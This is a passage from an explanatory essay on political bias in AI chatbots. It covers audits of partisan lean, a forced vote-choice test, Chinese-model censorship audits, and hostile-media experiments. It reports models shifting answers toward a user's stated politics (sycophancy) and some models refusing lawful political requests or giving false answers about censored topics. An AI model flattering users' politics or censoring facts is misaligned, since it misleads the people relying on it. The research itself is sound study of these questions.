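The view would be stronger if tests that do not use readers' impressions found the same lean. The Washington Post published one such test in June 2026, in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The newspaper put questions from the 2025 study to newer models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model sort the answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's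 in 98% of cases.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. OpenAI's model endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care, and it offered a purely right-leaning answer only once. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave left-leaning ones more often. Left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by 12 to 1 for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles.

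The Post's test used no survey respondents, yet OpenAI and Google ended up at the same two extremes as in 2025. That makes a shared reputation less plausible as the main explanation, though a reporter can have expectations too. The Post also reused the earlier study's questions and most of its instructions, so any fault in those would affect both tests. DeepSeek's result differs sharply from its near-neutral average in 2025, which could be due to the newer model or the much shorter answers.

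*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), compares six models' answers to 1,540 Pew Research Center survey questions with the answers Democrats and Republicans gave. Every model's answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most. Two shorter questionnaires also placed all six models on the left.

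Tests that agree that models lean left can disagree about which ones lean furthest. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer 46 policy questions while pretending to be American voters, and placed the answers on a scale built from a survey of 60,000 real voters. Every model landed on the Democratic side, but xAI's Grok models were on average the most conservative. Readers in the 2025 surveys had put xAI's models second-furthest left and then furthest left. The tests may have covered different versions of Grok, and answering as a voter is a different task from answering a voter's question. Claims about where Grok ranks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tester asked it to do.

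### Forcing a choice between candidates

On October 21, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in each of 479 races, three times per race. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) describes the method and data in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"). Convovo sent the questions through the programming interfaces that developers use to build the models into their own products. It named the race but not the candidates, told the models to pick one person without hedging, and let them search the web.

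| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Favored party's share of major-party choices | 97% | 92% |
| Favored party's share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

The 92% in International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) is a share of the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, not a share of races as the headline claims. It leaves out refusals.

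These percentages measure how consistently a model picks one party, not how strongly it favors that party. A model with a slight preference for the Democrat in every race would choose the Democrat every time, and so would a model with a strong preference. For the same reason, GPT's 97% here does not mean that OpenAI's model was more one-sided than in the Post's test, where it scored 80%.

Still, nonpartisan criteria such as experience or honesty would be very unlikely to produce either result across 479 races, and the two models can't both be applying the same criteria. The test also contradicts the claim that all AI models favor the left. Whether Grok moved right under political pressure is a separate question about oversight.

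Grok's choices depended heavily on the setup. In a follow-up, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed two things at once, we can't tell which one mattered. International Business Times UK reports that the two models differed starkly in their sources and search patterns, so some of the original gap may have come from the websites each one found.

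### Whether the tests reflect ordinary use

Developers respond to such results by saying that their customers do not use the models this way. Anthropic told the Post that the newspaper's test did not reflect how most people use the company's products, and that Claude normally has more room to add context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Convovo's own evidence supports the developers' point about ordinary use in the case of the forced choice between candidates, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the question that the models had answered through the programming interface.

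The objection predates these tests. In 2023, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticized a study that had reported a left lean, because the study tested an older model that ChatGPT did not use and made it pick from multiple-choice options. In the paper's own test, GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, refused to answer 33 of 62 political questions when asked directly, but gave opinions much more often when forced to choose an option.

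A similar criticism applies to the Post's instructions. Thirty words is barely enough for one argument, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often GPT-5.5 gives an ordinary user only one side. The instructions also forbade the first person, which makes it awkward for a model to reply that it has no political opinions. The 2025 study allowed longer answers but otherwise used the same instructions. Hiding the models' names from readers didn't fix this problem, because the instructions affect the answers before anyone reads them.

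Törnberg and Schimmel found a subtler difficulty, which is that the models' answers shift toward the politics the user claims to have. They repeated 500 of the most partisan survey questions after adding a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Without that sentence, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. With it, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to between 85% and 93%. The rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one on the researchers' main measure, though models that already lean left have less room to move left.

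Törnberg and Schimmel propose that models infer who is asking and adjust their answers. When the researchers asked six models to describe the person behind a question that gave no clues about the asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models also gave the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted. A model's account of its own workings may be unreliable, but the change in its answers is clear. The researchers accept that models lean left under standard prompts, but their results imply that this lean need not carry over to a user who has mentioned being conservative.

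Evidence from people's own ChatGPT accounts supports part of the developers' reply. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions in the last days before the midterms. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, although personalized answers leaned slightly toward the user's party. So Convovo's 97% is a poor guide to what a ChatGPT user sees.

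Other chatbots have been more willing to give voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude advised voting for Karen Bass, the incumbent, over the city council member Nithya Raman in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, by McQue (2026), also found that chatbots recommended candidates before the midterms. The programming interface matters too, because other companies build products on it. Their customers get whatever safeguards those companies choose to add, which may be fewer than in ChatGPT.

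### Who decides where the center is

Each of these tests needs a neutral point, but they set it in different ways. The 2025 study bases it on the judgments of American readers. Hall acknowledges that contested political questions have no ground truth, and recommends adjusting models as political norms change. If the public moved right on immigration, a model that had not changed would score further left. The study therefore claims less than some who cite it. It measures how far models depart from what Americans consider neutral, and a critic can accept that measurement without accepting American opinion as the standard for neutrality.

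The Post treated an answer as neutral if it included a position from each side. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini gave arguments for and against, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. Under the Post's scoring, Gemini's answer was the balanced one, and an answer that opposed wars of conquest could be counted as left-leaning, even though many conservatives would oppose them too.

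Even a scale built from real people's opinions depends on whose opinions are used. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, the same models appeared less moderate when compared with ordinary voters than with legislators and judges. Hiding developers' names does not help here either, because readers still have to decide what a fair answer would look like.

This dispute affects comparisons between models less than verdicts on a single model. Moving the neutral point to the left would bring OpenAI's models closer to it, but they would still be to the left of Google's. A measurement is therefore enough to support a user's claim that ChatGPT is further left than Gemini, but the claim that ChatGPT is further left than it should be also requires a norm that other people accept.

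## The view that a developer's identity is fair evidence of bias

Readers in the 2025 survey did not know which model had written each answer, but ordinary users know whether they are talking to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Some trust an answer less because of who made the model. On the third view of perceived bias, this can be sensible rather than prejudiced. Few users can check what a chatbot says about a protest in a distant country, so they have to decide how far to trust the source, and the developer's identity is part of the evidence.

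### How a claim changes trust in its source

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) describe a consumer who is unsure how good a news source is and updates their estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. The consumer thinks better of a source when its reports match what they already believed. Good sources mostly report the truth, so anyone who thinks a report is probably false has some reason to doubt its source.

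Suppose a protest turned violent, and either the police attacked first (A) or the protesters did (B). An honest source gets such questions right 90% of the time, while a biased one always says B, which favors the government. Two readers both think there is a 30% chance that their source is biased, but one gives A an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. The source then says B.

A biased source was certain to say B, so the readers need to know how likely an honest one was to say it. The first reader thinks there is a 20% chance that B is true, in which case an honest source says B 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that A is true, in which case it says B by mistake 10% of the time. The total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. The same calculation for the second reader gives 0.74. Bayes' rule is then:

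**suspicion after "B" = s / (s + (1 − s) × q)**

Here *s* is the reader's initial suspicion and *q* is the chance that an honest source says B. The first reader's suspicion rises from 30% to about 62%, and the second reader's to about 37%.

Now suppose the source is a chatbot whose developer works under state censorship, and both readers start with a suspicion of 60%.

| After the source says B | Reader who gave A 80% | Reader who gave A 20% |
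|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of bias, starting from 30% | 62% | 37% |
| Suspicion of bias, starting from 60% | 85% | 67% |
| Chance of A, starting from 30% suspicion | 61% | 9% |
| Chance of A, starting from 60% suspicion | 73% | 14% |

The second reader agrees with the chatbot but still ends up 67% sure that it is biased, because a censored model would have said B even if B were false. The first reader learns less from the chatbot the more they suspect it of bias. Hearing B lowers this reader's confidence in A from 80% to 61% if they were 30% sure beforehand that the chatbot was biased, but only to 73% if they were 60% sure.

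Both readers reason correctly from their starting points, yet with a suspicion of 30%, one ends up putting the chance of bias above 50% and the other below it. Someone who saw only their ratings would find a relative hostile media effect, because both suspect a pro-government bias and the reader who disagrees with the government suspects more of it. So a gap between partisans' ratings does not by itself show that either side is unreasonable.

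If the source had said A, both readers would have stopped suspecting it of bias, because the biased source in this example never says A. Real biased models are less consistent, but readers still have good reason to trust a model more when it criticizes the government of its developer's country.

### Testing sources against a faulty yardstick

The example takes the readers' opinions about the protest as given. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model how such opinions affect trust over many reports. People in the model learn which sources to trust by comparing each source's reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. A small bias in that reasoning can then produce a large difference in trust.

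For example, suppose a reader's hunches about the news correlate with the truth at only 0.1 and with the conservative line at 0.05, and the conservative line is unrelated to the truth on these issues. A perfectly accurate source will correlate with the hunches at 0.1. A source that always gives the conservative line, regardless of the facts, will correlate with them at 0.05, so it will look half as accurate as the perfect source although it is not accurate at all. If the hunches correlated with the truth at 0.5, the same bias would make the partisan source look only a tenth as accurate as the perfect one. The danger of mistaking a partisan source for an accurate one is greatest when people know little about a subject, as they do with many questions about foreign politics.

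Reading more widely may not help, because the reader judges every source by the same standard. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement can be about as large among people who see diverse sources as among those who see only like-minded ones. Readers can also become overconfident in their own hunches. Someone can therefore follow Bayes' rule and still end up distrusting an accurate model.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, firms slant reports toward their customers' beliefs to seem reliable, even though everyone may end up worse off. A chatbot that adjusts its answers to the user's stated politics, as Törnberg and Schimmel observed, could seem trustworthy to both conservatives and progressives for the same reason. Firms in the model slant less when customers get independent evidence of the truth. For a user who can't check individual answers about China, tests of the AI models are the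 closest substitute for that evidence.

### What audits of Chinese models have found

A starting suspicion of 60% is only an illustration, but Chinese law gives some grounds for a high figure. The 2023 rules require a company to pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a report that officials audit models for how often they respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

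Pan and Xu tested whether the models behave as one would expect under such rules. They asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The GPT and Llama models all refused less than 3% of the time.

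Other answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that the researchers scored for accuracy.

The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which we wouldn't expect if Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious about everything. Differences in training text probably contribute, since all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the effect of language was smaller than the gap between the two groups of models. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also had academic origins, so its low rate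 isn't enough to show that the rules cause the refusals. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish a cause.

They chose questions that a Chinese model was especially likely to refuse, so the rates are weak evidence of how it answers on other subjects. A refusal also favors one side only if the model would have answered a matching question about someone else. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a detailed plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but withheld the same help for Chinese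 cities.

However, the Chinese models' refusals did not always favor the government. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of the government, but only 41.7% of requests to express an opinion against it. Earlier research found a similar pattern among Chinese censors, who worry more about collective action than about criticism. Knowing that a model is Chinese is therefore not a good reason to expect it to promote the government at every opportunity.

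American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. These refusals may reflect the danger of organizing a petition in China, and the same concern could account for a small part of the Chinese models' refusals. Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful nonpolitical requests. The apparent difference between Chinese and American developers in this comparison disappeared when the researchers left out two of the four American models. A developer's nationality was therefore a good guide to how its models handled requests about China, but not to how readily they refused political requests in general.

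### Country or company

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) compared models by asking each to write social media posts based on two sets of 50 claims. One set contained uncontroversial facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other contained factual claims that reflect badly on the Chinese government, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers counted how often each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

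| Model | Developer | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google (US) | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 70% | 83% |

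Three of the four Chinese models avoided the critical claims far more than any American model did. The exception, GLM 5.2, complied more often on those claims than OpenAI's or Google's model. GLM 5.2 descends from ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models in the earlier audit. Two results three years apart are limited evidence, but they suggest that a user who knows the company can make a better guess than one who knows only the country.

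The comparison has limits. All the prompts were in English, and some of Kimi K3's refusals came from a filter on Moonshot's own service, which blocked 55 of 200 prompts before the model could answer. A company running a downloaded copy would not have that filter.

Models do not generally favor the country they come from. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues asked four models to rate world leaders on a five-point scale (*Do language models favor their home countries?*). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, which fits the censorship explanation. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Of the countries and regions tested, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

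By the reasoning in the protest example, DeepSeek's low rating of Xi on human rights is evidence that its censorship is incomplete. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model inherited views from its training text, much of which is in English. A developer's nationality by itself therefore seems to predict little. Knowing that a developer is Chinese is informative because the Chinese government can tell developers what their models may say and punish them if they disobey, whereas France does nothing comparable to Mistral.

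Critics of this distinction reply that American companies restrict their models too. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, who calls the comparison a false equivalence. Wang argues that American restrictions are typically meant for safety and are at least in principle open to public debate, while nobody can appeal the Chinese state's restrictions. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of a Chinese developer from the start on topics the state controls, but not to assume that an American developer's model is neutral on American politics.

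An American company's reputation can even lead people to expect the wrong political slant, as Elon Musk's did when readers rated xAI's models without knowing which company had made them. In the test by Chang and colleagues, Grok also rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, very favorably, contrary to Musk's stated views at the time.

### Topics and languages

Suspicion of bias should affect how a user reads an answer only where a biased source and an honest one would give different answers. For example, a user who thinks there is a 60% chance that DeepSeek is biased about Taiwan can reasonably ignore that suspicion when asking it for a bread recipe, if a censored model would give the same recipe as an honest one.

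The boundary between politically sensitive requests and ordinary ones is not always easy to see. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. However, the American coding company Cognition found no significant such effect in newer models, according to a column by Catherine Thorbecke in the Taipei Times (2026).

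A model's apparent bias can also depend on the language of the question. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An American agency has an interest in finding fault with Chinese models, so CAISI's statement that this one was relatively uncensored in English is more credible than a harsh verdict would have been. That statement is also hard to reconcile with Just Security's claim that, according to CAISI, alignment with the party deepens with every new Chinese model across languages.

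The language of a prompt can also bias a model's answers, even when the model is American. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, reports that the model's origin and the language of the prompt have independent effects. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the Chinese government in Chinese may therefore need some of the caution that an English speaker would use with DeepSeek.

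Official evidence about newer models may be getting scarcer. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. If so, users have to rely on academic audits or on results for models that companies have since replaced.

### When a Chinese model changes hands

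DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and train it further. If someone else has trained the model further, it is unclear whose identity should count as evidence of bias. Developers can also distill a model, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, asks what nationality an American model has if its makers distilled it from a Chinese model that was itself distilled from an American one.

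The evidence on whether censorship survives distillation is mixed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship of DeepSeek-R1 persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from it. But when the San Francisco company CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the censorship did not carry over. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the original answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in them. Albergotti reports that CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. CTGT tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship failed to transfer. Whether censorship transfers may depend on the subject of the training answers, since CTGT built its model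 for financial reasoning.

Developers can also retrain a model. Cognition built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and reported that, after Cognition's further training, it scored about as well as leading American models on tests for propaganda and censorship. Thorbecke concludes in the Taipei Times that national origin is a poor proxy for reliability, and that whether outsiders can inspect a model matters more. Cognition was testing its own product, but anyone with the original Kimi weights can at least measure what that model does.

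Just Security argues the opposite, that a Chinese model carries the party's talking points even when it runs on American computers. This is true of some downloaded models, because training can build censorship into the weights. Both sides still want tests, and Just Security would apply the same standard to American and foreign models. Once a good test exists for a particular model and topic, the developer's nationality should add little to a user's judgment of that model's answers.

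A developer's nationality may still matter for later versions of a model. A test measures one version, and a government that controls the developer can demand changes to the next, which users of the company's own app may receive without noticing. A downloaded copy does not change this way. The case for judging by nationality is therefore stronger for a Chinese company's app than for an American product built on that company's weights, although a headline might call both Chinese AI.

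### Where the rational account runs out

Bayesian reasoning can justify much suspicion, but not everything partisans do. In the protest example, both readers become more confident in B when the source says B, because the source might be honest. Two people who agree about how honest and biased sources behave cannot move in opposite directions when they hear the same claim. The supporters and opponents of the death penalty who read the same mixed evidence in 1979 moved further apart, so they must have differed in more than their starting opinions.

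The two readers also agree that the source said B, whereas the partisans in the Beirut experiment disagreed even about what the broadcasts had contained. A reader who has forgotten half of an answer, or remembers a sentence that was not in it, is not drawing an inference about the source.

A defender of the rational account could reply that many remarks are ambiguous. If a chatbot calls the situation in Xinjiang "complex", a reader who knows that the developer works under censorship has some reason to read the word as an evasion, and can fairly use that knowledge to interpret the answer. But the reader may then count the evasion as new evidence that the model is censored, become more suspicious, and read the next ambiguous answer more harshly. This violates Bayes' rule by counting the same suspicion twice, first in interpreting the answer and then in judging the source. Experiments that change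 only the developer's nationality can show how much readers rely on the label, but to find out whether readers count it twice, researchers would also have to ask them what they think the answer said.

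## Whether opposing partisans see opposite bias in the same AI text

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican read the same chatbot answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and each says which party the answer favors. If perceived bias comes from the reader, each should say it favors the other party. If they are noticing a real slant, both should name the same party. If they are reasoning from what they already believe, as in the protest example, each should see more bias the further the answer is from those beliefs.

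These predictions overlap more than they seem to. Suppose negative ratings mean a left-leaning slant, and partisanship shifts each reader's rating half a point toward the opposing side. An answer with a slant of −0.2 gets −0.7 from a conservative and +0.3 from a liberal, so they disagree about the direction. With the same shift, an answer with a slant of −1 gets −1.5 and −0.5, so they agree that it leans left. Opponents see opposite slants only when a text is close enough to neutral that its slant is smaller than the shift, so agreement on direction is compatible with the relative hostile media effect.

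Rational inference can produce opposite ratings too. Suppose one reader thinks the evidence strongly favors gun control and another thinks it goes strongly against it. A balanced answer conflicts with both readers' beliefs, so each has some reason to suspect that the source favors the other side. To separate inference from partisan loyalty, researchers would have to compare people on the same side who hold different beliefs about the facts.

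| Readers and text | If loyalty shifts ratings | If readers notice a real slant | If readers infer bias from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, balanced text | Opposite directions | Both near neutral | Opposite directions |
| Opponents, strongly slanted text | Same direction, different amounts | Same direction, same amount | Same direction, different amounts |
| Allies with different beliefs, same text | Similar ratings | Similar ratings | Different ratings |

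### Headlines about Trump

In one experiment, opponents and supporters of Donald Trump saw opposite bias in some cases and agreed on its direction in others. In January 2021, Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, showed 511 Americans 15 headlines about Trump. They had used a language model to rewrite real headlines with the opposite slant or none, and after a pretest they kept five headlines against Trump, five neutral ones and five in his favor. Each participant read all 15 under one of three bylines: a staff reporter, an "automated journalism algorithm", or both. Jia and Liu then compared the bias ratings of 336 Trump opponents and 148 supporters, on a scale from −5 (against Trump) to +5 (for Trump).

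| Average rating (opponents / supporters) | Algorithm | Algorithm and reporter | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Trump headlines | −1.95 / −3.02 | −2.13 / −3.25 | −1.98 / −2.91 |
| Neutral headlines | +0.51 / −0.37 | +0.30 / −0.55 | +0.38 / −0.10 |
| Pro-Trump headlines | +1.51 / +0.73 | +1.38 / +0.76 | +1.40 / +1.22 |

Both groups agreed on which way the slanted headlines leaned, but each group saw more bias in headlines that leaned against it. On average, each group also saw the neutral headlines as slanted toward the other side. The exception was the supporters' rating of neutral headlines with the reporter's byline, which averaged −0.10, too close to zero to distinguish from neutral.

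The gap between the groups was about one point for anti-Trump headlines and between 0.2 and 0.8 for pro-Trump ones, so loyalty did not simply shift every rating by the same amount. Beliefs about the facts may explain some of the difference. "Donald Trump Lied About His State of The Union Ratings" makes an accusation that Trump's opponents probably believed and his supporters probably did not. One of the pro-Trump headlines, "Senate Approves Budget in Crucial Step for Trump's Tax Overhaul", reports a vote that neither side would deny.

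A headline about Trump is very different from a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage. A headline gives readers little to forget or misclassify. Some of the rewritten headlines were also ungrammatical. "Neutral" meant only that the average rating from 90 pretest participants was not reliably different from zero.

### The machine heuristic

Jia and Liu expected a wider gap under the reporter's byline than under the algorithm's, partly because a journalist's name had produced more hostility than a student's in the earlier research on genetically modified food. They found no significant difference between the bylines. When they adjusted for people's attitudes to automated journalism, the gap on anti-Trump headlines was, if anything, wider under the algorithm's byline (p = 0.052).

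This result counts against the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) traces the idea to a 2001 study by Sundar and Nass, in which people found news more credible when they thought a machine, rather than a journalist, had selected it. Sundar later argued that a cue in the interface, such as a byline, can trigger the rule before the reader weighs the text. Partisans who think a program wrote an article have no journalist's politics to suspect, so they might see less bias against their side.

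Early experiments gave this some support. Cloudy and colleagues (2021) showed people a Facebook preview with a neutral headline about a new report on abortion. Naming an AI as the author strengthened their belief in machine objectivity, which was associated with lower perceived hostility. But the preview contained no arguments for a partisan to object to. Waddell (2019) attributed stories to Fox News or MSNBC as well as to an author. Readers perceived less bias when a machine and a journalist shared the byline, which indirectly raised the story's credibility. But the shared byline also made the author seem less human, which lowered credibility.

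*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* tested the idea with a full article. In September and November 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, 1,197 Americans read an article labeled as coming from USA Today, with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. On a seven-point scale, an AI byline lowered perceived hostility by 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, compared with a journalist's byline. A byline shared by an AI and a journalist had no significant effect on average.

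The pattern within those averages does not fit the machine heuristic. In both experiments, the AI byline made no reliable difference to people who already thought well of AI, even though they should rely on that heuristic most. The whole effect came from people with negative or moderate attitudes toward AI. The researchers suggest that these participants had expected worse writing from a machine and were pleasantly surprised. If so, the benefit should fade as people get used to competent AI writing.

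The measure may also reflect something other than perceived bias. One of its questions asked whether the author opposed gun regulation. Someone who doubts that a program can oppose anything would answer no, without finding the article any fairer.

In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), participants saw AI journalists as less biased than human journalists but trusted the humans more. They also found stories less credible the further the outlet's politics were from their own. Loyalty to their own side or inferences about the outlet could explain this.

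In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of social media posts and asked half of them which post in each pair was more trustworthy. The researchers rotated the same headlines among different sources. Participants chose posts from outlets on their own side 64% of the time, from opposing outlets 40% of the time, and from a fictitious "AI News" 41% of the time. Even people who generally trusted AI rated its news no better than the other side's. The question did not mention bias, so participants may have worried about errors rather than slant.

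The heuristic should be even weaker for a chatbot with a political reputation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans who had read nothing about AI bias in the experiment were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against their party.

### Tests with chatbot answers

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the three predictions on actual chatbot answers. Each of its 7,434 American participants took a side on four of 20 issues, such as the death penalty or school vouchers, and then read one AI answer to a question about each. The questions came from Reddit posts, and participants did not know which model had replied. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is biased against my view".

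The researchers turned these ratings into scores from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning neither agree nor disagree. They tested five models' default answers, GPT-5.4 answers that argued for one side, and balanced answers that gave each side a paragraph of the same length.

| Average approval | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
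| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, people on both sides tended to disagree that the balanced answers were biased against their own view. The hostile media effect predicts the opposite, and it should appear most clearly in balanced answers. Stray and colleagues report that these answers scored above 0.60 with both sides on the statement about bias and on the other statements. They reversed the scores for the statement about bias, so a higher score means stronger disagreement that the answer was biased against the reader's view.

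A few people did react as the perceiver view predicts, calling an answer one-sided even though it gave each side equal space. Participants strongly disliked the balanced answer in only 4% of cases. An AI model that sorted their comments found complaints of one-sidedness in 45% of those cases, or about 2% of all readings of balanced answers.

Other critics recognized the balance but objected to it. The balanced answer lost 26% of conservatives' approval on abortion and 14% of liberals' approval on moving police funding to social services, compared with an answer arguing their own side. The researchers attribute these losses to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". This is the different-standards mechanism from the Beirut experiment.

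The study probably understates how committed partisans react. Anyone with even a slight preference had to choose a side, so the averages include many people who care little about the issue. Lukewarm partisans showed no general hostile bias in the pilot studies for the Beirut experiment either.

GPT's default answers scored 0.12 higher with the liberal side than with the conservative side, but the two sides scored the balanced answers almost equally. If conservatives simply distrusted AI more, they should have scored the balanced answers lower too, so the gap must have come largely from the text. This fits the 2025 survey, in which, as Harrison reported, members of both parties perceived a left lean. However, the scores measure approval rather than perceived bias, and people may approve of an answer simply because they agree with it.

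Readers can also recognize a deliberate slant in a chatbot. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with fact-checking chatbots designed to lean left or right. Most participants identified the lean correctly. People paired with an opposing bot usually placed it further from their own politics than people paired with a like-minded one did. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one with the opposing bot will report the greater distance about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of that distance is real, so the comparison does not measure how much anyone exaggerated.

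Superficial rewording may not change these perceptions. In the first study in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced slanted words in left-leaning news articles, but conservative readers did not find the new versions significantly less biased. This is weak evidence that words such as "complex" and "balance" did not by themselves make the neutral answers in the 2025 survey seem fairer. The researchers suggest that rewording may not overcome people's defensiveness toward the other side's media.

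### When two users get different answers

These experiments all showed opposing partisans the same texts. Outside the laboratory, a Democrat and a Republican who disagree about ChatGPT may be describing different answers, because they phrase their questions differently and the chatbot may remember what they have said before. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT typically Republican or Democratic statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers shifted toward the politics the statements implied. Without such statements, the answers most resembled those for left-leaning users.

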